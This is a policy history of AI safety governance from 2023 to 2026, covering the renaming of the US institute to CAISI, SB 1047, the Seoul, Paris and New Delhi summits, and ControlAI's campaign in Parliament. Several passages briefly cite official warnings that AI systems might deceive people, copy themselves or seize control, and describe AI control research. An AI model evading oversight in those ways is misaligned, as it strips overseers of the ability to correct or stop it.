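In *Biden and AI* (Cruz and Gramm, 2024), a *Wall Street Journal* article, Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm argued against regulation by crediting Bill Clinton's hands-off approach to the internet with the growth that followed, and accused Biden of impeding innovation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act and thought the order laid the groundwork for further rules. In a letter to the Justice Department, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's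 *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz also complained that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU on AI. Cruz saw working with Sunak's institute as a way of importing European regulation, although Sunak had refused to rush into regulating.

The complaint about left-wing ideas was more popular at rallies. In Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban AI censorship of Americans on his first day back in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", Fortune (2024) reported. The party instead wanted AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing".

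This complaint concerned real rules. Defense One (2024) noted that the order had already led to safeguards on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and that a new rule applied anti-discrimination law to AI in health programmes. Conservatives who disliked such rules had reason to oppose the order. But the rules had little to do with reporting a model's ability to help make a nerve agent, and Trump could have repealed them while keeping the reports.

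Cruz rejected the idea of existential risk in a statement for a Senate hearing in September 2023, before Biden signed his executive order on AI. "AI is computer code developed by humans. It is not a murderous robot," he wrote in the statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee titled *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. He accused Biden and some in Congress of using "doomsday AI scenarios" to justify more regulation, and proposed a pause on regulation instead of a pause on AI. In July 2024 he called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and said nobody had ever seen AI do such damage.

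Asking for evidence is fair, but we can't infer much about a system more capable than its makers from the fact that weaker ones have been harmless. The institute's job was to collect better evidence.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz also argued that people believed in the danger because AI companies exaggerated their products' power. He said the companies placed former employees in government to write rules that would protect them from smaller rivals, then applauded the result. The trade unions and campaigners who wrote to Sunak before Bletchley had also feared that the companies would shape the rules, but they wanted stronger regulation, while Cruz wanted less.

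The platform takes no position on extinction. Trump told an interviewer in February 2024 that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing around, although he was mainly talking about fake videos. Elon Musk, who campaigned for Trump that year, had both signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development and complained about "woke AI".

### The bill to make the institute permanent

Meanwhile, senators from both parties tried to give the institute a basis in law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have authorised the institute, directed it to develop voluntary guidelines and set up places to test models with the national laboratories. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* also lists the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker among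 the bill's sponsors. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

The committee postponed its consideration of the bill from May 2024 to 31 July. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz had by then filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the whole text. He told the committee that the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of historical bias among the technology's risks.

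Cruz tried to use the bill to rescind Biden's order, but the committee blocked him by 14 votes to 12 along party lines, Communications Daily (2024) reported. The committee also rejected his proposal to require congressional approval for technology agreements with foreign governments. It accepted what he called a "no woke AI" amendment, which would stop federal agencies from requiring AI policies to promote critical race theory. It also accepted an amendment to keep people with links to the big technology companies out of policymaking, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). Democrats had a majority, so neither amendment could have passed if they had all voted against it. The committee then approved the bill.

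Republicans who supported the institute did not talk about extinction. *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, presented the measure as a way to keep America ahead in AI. In September, the House science committee approved a group of AI bills (Hendrix 2024). One of the committee's bills that month would have created a similar body at NIST, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so a Republican-led committee was already dropping "safety" from the name while Biden was still president.

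Neither chamber passed a bill to authorise the institute before the Congress ended in January 2025, so the bills lapsed. Opposition to the institute was probably only part of the reason. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) had warned in the summer that very little time remained for floor votes before the election. Cruz's amendments used up some of that time, and after Trump won in November, Republicans had good reason to wait and write their own version.

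### California's Democrats disagree

Democrats controlled California's legislature and governorship, so Republican opposition could not decide the outcome there. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to address extreme risks. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or cyber-attacks causing at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

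The state senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Legislators were about to take their final votes in the week the federal institute signed its agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). By then, several of the state's best-known Democrats opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored proven ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it if it passed.

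Lofgren and Cruz both thought the risk of extinction was too speculative to base laws on, but Cruz didn't think discrimination by AI justified new rules either. OpenAI opposed the bill, but after it was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored where people used a model. Both points make sense for most harms but are weaker for loss of control, which is more likely to come from the most capable systems, wherever people use them. In 2024 those systems were usually the most expensive. Newsom did not reject the concern behind the bill, since he accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe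 before acting.

### Trump takes office

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The companies no longer had to report their training plans and test results to the government. Agencies immediately froze work on the policies Biden had started, according to Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He told Fortune (2025) that a second order, which Trump signed three days later, was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. In that order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan, but he did not tell them to close the institute (Federal Register, 2025).

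Kelly left as director in early February and later joined Anthropic. The administration scrapped plans for institute staff to attend the Paris summit that month.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, and he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship. He suggested that when large companies asked for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. Cruz had made the same complaints about regulation and political content, and had shown the same suspicion of the companies' motives. Vance allowed that some safety concerns remained legitimate, and he did not argue that losing control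 of AI was impossible, but he treated safety concerns as a distraction from building AI.

Later that month, news organisations reported that NIST expected to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees, who were mostly recent recruits with little job protection. This alarmed the institute's supporters because almost everyone there was new. NIST eventually dismissed about 70 people across the agency, and it is unclear how many worked for the institute. In March NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that dropped all mention of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request to help reduce "ideological bias".

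### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". This was wrong about the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone and whose agreements with companies concerned testing, not what people could say. But the complaint helps explain the new name, because Lutnick was repeating the Republican platform's objections to Biden's order.

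Lutnick's language broke with the Biden administration's approach more than the tasks he set did. CAISI would remain in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for national security risks and help write voluntary standards. Lutnick called it industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing, almost the same role Biden had given the institute in an October 2024 memorandum on national security.

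But Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included weapons, cyber-attacks and the evasion of human control, and Lutnick's list omits only the last. He may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude it, since Cruz had dismissed existential dangers as "theoretical". Staff could argue that deception by a model is demonstrable, because they can produce it in a test, but Lutnick's statement did not include looking for it in American systems among their tasks. He told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI from America's adversaries. He also gave it the new task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

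Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected support from both parties. His group wanted the institute to survive and had an interest in describing Lutnick's decision as generously as possible. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. Testing remained on the task list, which supports MacKenzie, but the list also supports Carvao's view that the government now wanted to discuss different risks.

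The administration renamed the body again in 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeated Lutnick's tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The July action plan

On 23 July Trump's White House published its AI Action Plan, the strategy he had ordered in January. The plan expanded the work of CAISI, which was to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyber-attacks and weapons, look for backdoors in foreign systems and check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks, which would satisfy Cruz's complaint about the earlier guidance.

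The plan also called for research into interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and AI control (keeping a model's behaviour within limits even if its makers cannot trust it). CAISI was to help run this programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. People who fear loss of control had been asking for this work, but the White House justified it mainly by the need for predictable systems in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. The subject had been missing from Lutnick's list in June but was back in government policy seven weeks later.

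The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, pointed out that agencies were not legally obliged to carry out the plan. It later estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to complete all the tasks in the plan and in Lutnick's announcement, and $26 million for a basic version. In the 2026 financial year CAISI had about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund.

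By the end of July 2025, the administration had ended Biden's order, the reporting duties and the government's support for research on fairness in the institute's partnerships. It had renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title. It had kept the office in NIST, the voluntary agreements, the tests for weapons and hacking, and some of the senior researchers. Christiano was still head of AI safety a year later, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Congress had still not written any of CAISI's duties into law.

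### Ninety-nine votes to one

Republicans were also trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Cruz took it up in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. Supporters feared that every state would have different rules. The conservative Club for Growth did not want California and Colorado to "regulate AI to death", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

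Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's state, stayed quiet, Government Technology reported. Blackburn worried about Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. More than 130 organisations working on children's safety and consumer protection objected that the new wording would still make such laws hard to enforce, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies". Blackburn abandoned it within about a day and proposed removing the moratorium altogether.

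The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in the early hours of 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. Cruz voted against his own proposal once it was clear he had lost, so the figure overstates how many senators had opposed it all along.

The vote is good evidence that senators did not trust Congress to take powers away from the states without passing a federal law in their place, but it is little evidence of what they thought about extinction. The moratorium would have blocked state laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots and unfair insurance decisions as well as on frontier models, and its opponents mostly cited the first three. Fear of losing control of AI was a strong reason to vote against it, but senators who had never heard of that risk had strong reasons too. Some opponents did worry about future AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican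 in the House, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that it was dangerous to tie the states' hands until then.

### Britain and America compared

Both institutes continued after a change of government, though no Act protected them. The table compares the features a new government could have changed.

| | Britain under Labour, to February 2025 | United States under Trump, to July 2025 |
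|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" | "Safety" gave way to "Standards and Innovation" |
| Remit | Bias research removed, loss of control kept | Loss of control missing from the June list, research on AI control in the July plan |
| Leadership | Chair stayed | Director left, head of AI safety stayed |
| Testing | Continued by voluntary agreement | Continued by voluntary agreement |

Of the institutes' work, model testing survived best in both countries. Its survival was less expected in the United States, because Trump had campaigned against the order that led to the American institute, whereas Labour had promised to strengthen the British one. Trump's decision to keep testing models therefore suggests that testing had support outside the Democratic Party.

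The two governments differed more over loss of control. Peter Kyle kept it among his institute's subjects, but Lutnick left it out of the tasks he gave CAISI in June.

Neither country passed a law to protect its institute. Starmer had a large majority in the Commons and could probably have passed one, but his ministers never introduced a bill. In Washington, senators from both parties wrote a bill and got it through committee, but it had to compete for time in a Congress that was about to end.

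## 2024 to 2026: other governments' institutes and the later summits

The governments that met at Bletchley agreed to keep meeting, and their next three summits were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Bletchley had been a "Safety" summit, but the South Korean hosts named theirs only after the city, the French chose "Action" and the Indians chose "Impact". The summits' final texts also shifted away from safety. In Seoul, ministers described how an AI system might escape human oversight. Less than two years later, in New Delhi, a much larger group of governments endorsed a declaration that does not mention frontier AI.

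### Seoul, May 2024: thresholds for severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a short declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. In their declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not describe any extreme danger.

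The ministers were much more explicit. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined "to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley signatories had referred only to "unintended issues of control".

Four of the ministerial statement's 19 paragraphs deal with severe risks. In them, the ministers also promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without extra precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The promise was not binding, but an agreed threshold would have been useful because a government that had accepted one in advance would find it awkward to allow a model that crossed it.

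Sunak's government promoted this part of the agreement most keenly. Its announcement led with the severe risks and left innovation and inclusivity to the third bullet point. Yoon Suk-yeol, South Korea's conservative president, gave the three goals more equal weight, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither text.

AI companies themselves promised in Seoul to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that several of the companies had still not published the safety plans they had promised.

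### Paris, February 2025: the thresholds disappear

France hosted the next summit, with India as co-chair. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains one three-sentence paragraph on safety. In it the signatories praise Bletchley and Seoul, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on AI transparency and risks to "information integrity". They do not mention weapons, human oversight or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss in Paris.

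Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January whose safety paragraph is word for word the one that governments signed twelve days later, so the wording was not a last-minute change. If any government asked for stronger language in that time, it did not get it.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, Transformer reported. She was milder in an AFP report carried by The News International, saying that the French did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks". Macron was also promoting investment in AI in France, and announced more than €109 billion of it, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

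People who wanted to discuss loss of control had to do so outside the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes sessions on security threats and company safety plans that organisers hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city. It adds that present harms also got little attention at the summit. Campaigners had complained in 2023 that talk of extinction was distracting from discrimination and job losses, but when the French hosts dropped extinction, they gave most of the time to investment.

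In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who had criticised Bletchley, welcomed the summit's move away from rhetoric about existential threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to that move, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement to Euronews (2025).

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but the list of signatories does not show which governments were unworried by extreme risk. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the text's multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Paris either.

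### New Delhi, February 2026: a text that almost anyone could sign

The Indian government's summit was the largest so far and the first in a developing country. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi Declaration when it came out, and the list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92. It includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Because these rival governments could all endorse the declaration in the same week, it was unlikely to require much of any of them.

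Under "Secure and Trusted AI", one of the declaration's seven themes, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and mention a shared online collection of testing tools. They do not say what AI might do that would make security necessary. The companies' new commitments were also milder than those they made in Seoul. IAPS describes the new commitments as promises to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

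Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and was delighted with the change. He recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) that JD Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. In SpaceDaily's version of the remarks, he complained that too many international meetings still kept up an "atmosphere of fear". *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government endorsed the declaration anyway. Brookings (2026) took this to mean Washington might support international cooperation as long as it stayed voluntary.

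Britain endorsed it too, although it is hardly more practical or more frank about national security than the Paris text, which British officials had rejected on those grounds. The more obvious difference is that the United States signed this time, which strengthens the suspicion that Britain had followed Washington in Paris.

The most prominent warnings in New Delhi came from the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence and, according to IAPS, suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Perrigo that most governments did so little with such forecasts partly because companies build frontier models almost entirely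 in the United States and China, so other countries have few means of influencing them. This is a fair account of their weakness, but it doesn't explain why they stopped mentioning the danger when they had nothing to lose by mentioning it.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. Its stated aims again include "safe use". But La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, listed the threats from AI as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. He was speaking for about 40 countries, so the list may not be exactly his own. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group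 of large economies in 2027 and could also raise existential risk there.

### The network of institutes

The Seoul leaders had also said they wanted their testing institutes to work together. On 21 November 2024, just over two weeks after Trump won the American election, officials met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the leaders' text in Seoul but did not join separately, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

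In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The important change was the removal of the word "safety", which MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, but neither reason explains why the members dropped "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator. According to Mando Rachovitsa, the other members had at first refused a British and American proposal for a new name, which suggests that the pressure came from those two governments.

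All ten members stayed in the network, and in 2026 they met in Seoul and finished their first joint guidance, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It tells outside testers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to get a model to show the most it can do, and how to report results so that others can compare them. Such guidance is necessary because two institutes may reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can help to make a weapon if one works to draw out its abilities and the other simply asks it once. The guidance is as useful to governments that want reliable chatbots as to those that fear extinction, which probably helps to explain why the network has outlasted the enthusiasm of 2024.

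### Four countries and one change of party

| Country | Institute | Leader at the time | Later leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founded February 2024 | Fumio Kishida, Liberal Democratic Party | Shigeru Ishiba, then Sanae Takaichi, same party |
| Canada | Founded November 2024 | Justin Trudeau, Liberal | Mark Carney, same party |
| South Korea | Founded November 2024 | Yoon Suk-yeol, People Power Party | Lee Jae-myung, Democratic Party |
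| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Anthony Albanese, Labor | No change before the decision |

Three of these countries changed leaders, but power passed to a rival party only in South Korea. The Canadian and Japanese cases therefore show only that an institute remained after its founder left office, not that the opposition would have kept it.

Yoon's government opened the South Korean institute inside a state electronics laboratory in late November 2024, to study and test the risks of advanced AI. Days later Yoon declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him. On 26 December, while he was suspended from office, the Assembly passed a general law on AI by 260 votes to 1. The law lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, and it requires the developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the risks. Parties otherwise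 in open conflict gave the institute the kind of legal basis that its British and American counterparts lacked.

The vote is weaker evidence of concern about extreme risk than it appears, because most of the law promotes the AI industry, and a member could support it for that reason alone. Lee, who won the presidency in June 2025, promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He kept the institute, and the law took effect under him in January 2026.

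In Canada, Trudeau's government gave its institute C$50 million over five years to study the dangers of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. His separate bill to regulate AI died when he ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Carney, who replaced him that March, appointed the country's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said he would emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits more. The institute kept its name and its place in the network. For the 2026 meeting, its staff wrote that testers should publish openly, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

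Kishida's government set up the Japanese institute to develop standards and methods for testing AI, and placed it, with a staff of about 23, inside a public technology agency. In 2025, under Ishiba, parliament passed a law that promotes AI and contains no penalties for companies. Neither Ishiba nor Takaichi closed the institute, and it remained in the network in 2026.

Albanese's Australian government had signed in Seoul and joined the network a year before it had an institute of its own. On 25 November 2025 it announced the AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million over four years, to test new models and advise regulators. A week later it published a national AI plan that abandoned an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. The network dropped "safety" from its name two weeks after the institute was announced.

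As in Britain and America, new leaders kept the testing bodies they inherited, while governments talked more about growth and delayed or softened binding rules. Canada's change of emphasis happened within one party, as did Britain's under Labour, so the parties' positions on AI can't be the whole explanation. American pressure and a worldwide race for investment fit the timing better.

The Republican charge that a safety institute was a cover for censorship and left-wing ideas does not seem to have spread much beyond the United States. Peter Kyle's remarks about free speech and bias are the nearest British equivalent, and the new leaders of Canada, South Korea and Japan did not rename their institutes to escape it.

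### The European Union: softer words, firmer law

In a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. She is a German conservative and president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. National governments nominate the commissioners, who come from several parties, and she needs votes from the centre-left and the liberals as well as her own side. The EU therefore has no close equivalent to an opposition waiting to replace her and reverse her policy, as Trump reversed Joe Biden's.

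By the Paris summit her tone had changed. CSIS reports that she called leadership in AI "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of EU money to add to €150 billion pledged by industry.

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office powers that no British or American institute has. The office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, require changes if it finds a serious risk, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The code of practice that companies can use to show they are complying lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. Most of the Act concerns other things, such as AI in hiring and policing, so the vote does not show how many members were worried about extinction. Still, von der Leyen could stop quoting the sentence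 about extinction without affecting any company's duties, whereas the British institute's work depended on what ministers wanted at the time.

### China: warnings without an opposition

Chinese officials have described loss of control more vividly than most Western governments have. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024, a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. In Paris, Chinese representatives launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, though CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently.

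China has no legal opposition party that can attack these warnings or demand that the government act on them, so they show what the leadership permits officials to say and very little about how far Chinese politicians agree. The leadership also has a diplomatic reason for the warnings. It wants AI governance to run through international bodies in which China has a strong voice, and appearing cautious helps its case against an American government that rejects such governance outright. China sent a small delegation to New Delhi, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. The delegation's leader, vice-minister Chen Jiachang, called for deeper cooperation on governing AI. IAPS noted that he did not mention the world AI organisation that China had proposed the previous summer.

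## March 2025 to July 2026: a cross-party campaign in the British Parliament

Labour's ministers had promised to act by spring 2025 on their plan to put AISI into law, and to consult on legal duties for frontier AI developers. By January 2026 they had published neither a bill nor a consultation. Meanwhile, a small campaign group called ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British legislators to ask for the rules Labour had promised. Its supporters came from almost every party, but very few of them could decide government policy.

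### Briefing legislators one at a time

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a ban would probably cost him money.

In late 2024 ControlAI's staff began writing to politicians they had never met, offering each a private briefing on extinction risk and asking them to sign a public statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a colleague, about three full-time advisers did this work. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Among the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, just under half signed afterwards.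 ControlAI's mailing-list subscribers in Britain also sent more than 10,000 emails, which account for only five to ten signatures.

Both assessors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. They also compare it with a faster one, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership and signed up 87 MPs in about a year from March 2011, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had after sixteen months. However, Parliament already had many Eurosceptics in 2011, while few MPs in 2024 had thought much about superintelligence.

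ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office and gave it a draft bill. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one with ControlAI. Ministers have many reasons to meet companies, so the figures don't show that lobbying delayed the bill.

### What the signatories agreed to

In ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement*, the signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They welcome specialised AI, such as medical systems, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

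This text was stronger than the one governments agreed at Bletchley, which asked for no binding law and did not mention superintelligence. It was still much weaker than ControlAI's own position. Nobody who signed it promised to support a ban, vote for ControlAI's bill or defy a party whip. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a member could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely. The request at the end also suited both main parties. Labour members were asking for something in their own manifesto, and Conservatives could remind voters that Labour had not delivered it.

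### Who signed

ControlAI announced on 9 December 2025 that it had more than 100 supporters (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). Its list in May 2026 had 120 names: 44 MPs, 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. ControlAI does not give their parties, so the table adds them for the MPs and peers. The figures for the Lords are approximate because some peers have changed allegiance.

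| Party | MPs | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 9 |
| Conservative | 3 | 17 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 3 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 1 |
| Green | 4 | 0 |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 0 |
| No party, including bishops | 0 | 14 |

Labour has the most MPs on the list, but its 25 are only about 6 per cent of those it elected in 2024. The Conservatives elected 121 and the Liberal Democrats 72. Plaid Cymru and the Greens elected four each, and all eight signed. No Reform UK MP did. In the Lords the Conservatives are the largest group. Peers don't face voters and their parties have less control over them, so they could take up an unfamiliar cause more easily. ControlAI had not met most MPs, and serving ministers could hardly sign a complaint about their own government's delay, so the low numbers in the Commons are not all due to refusals.

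The best-known Conservative signatory is Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former AI minister. Sunak's government had refused to rush into regulation, but by December 2025 Camrose wanted binding global rules with "tripwires", which would require developers to test very powerful models and fit them with off switches. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, helped lead the campaign. Other signatories include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives.

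McDonnell and Swayne went further in March 2026, when they co-sponsored an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted it with input from ControlAI. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and required the minister to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Their support is better evidence of cross-party agreement than the 120 signatures, because they backed a specific power for a minister. But the amendment would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence, and the shutdown power would be useful only while people could still switch the system off.

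### Westminster Hall, 10 December 2025

The day after ControlAI's announcement, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, where they cannot vote on the subject. Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces the debate. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened it with a speech that PauseAI, another campaign group, had helped him prepare. He warned that advanced AI might "cause the end of our species" and asked for a cross-party AI bill.

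Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted superintelligence banned worldwide until scientists agreed that companies could build it safely. He suggested that Britain bring America and China together for another safety summit, since the later summits had prioritised growth. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP, objected that a few companies were deciding humanity's future in private. Both had signed ControlAI's statement.

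Most of the other speakers were more concerned with present harms, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, sexual deepfakes, scams that clone a relative's voice, and the use of novelists' work without payment. Sarah Russell, another Labour signatory, worried about armed forces using systems that nobody fully understands, but spent most of her three minutes on bias against women. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked a series of questions about chatbots and online hate, then asked for a bill that would make companies evaluate frontier models before release. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, also asked when the bill would come, and proposed an AI safety agency that Britain could host. The demand for an AI bill was therefore popular partly because speakers could have different bills in mind.

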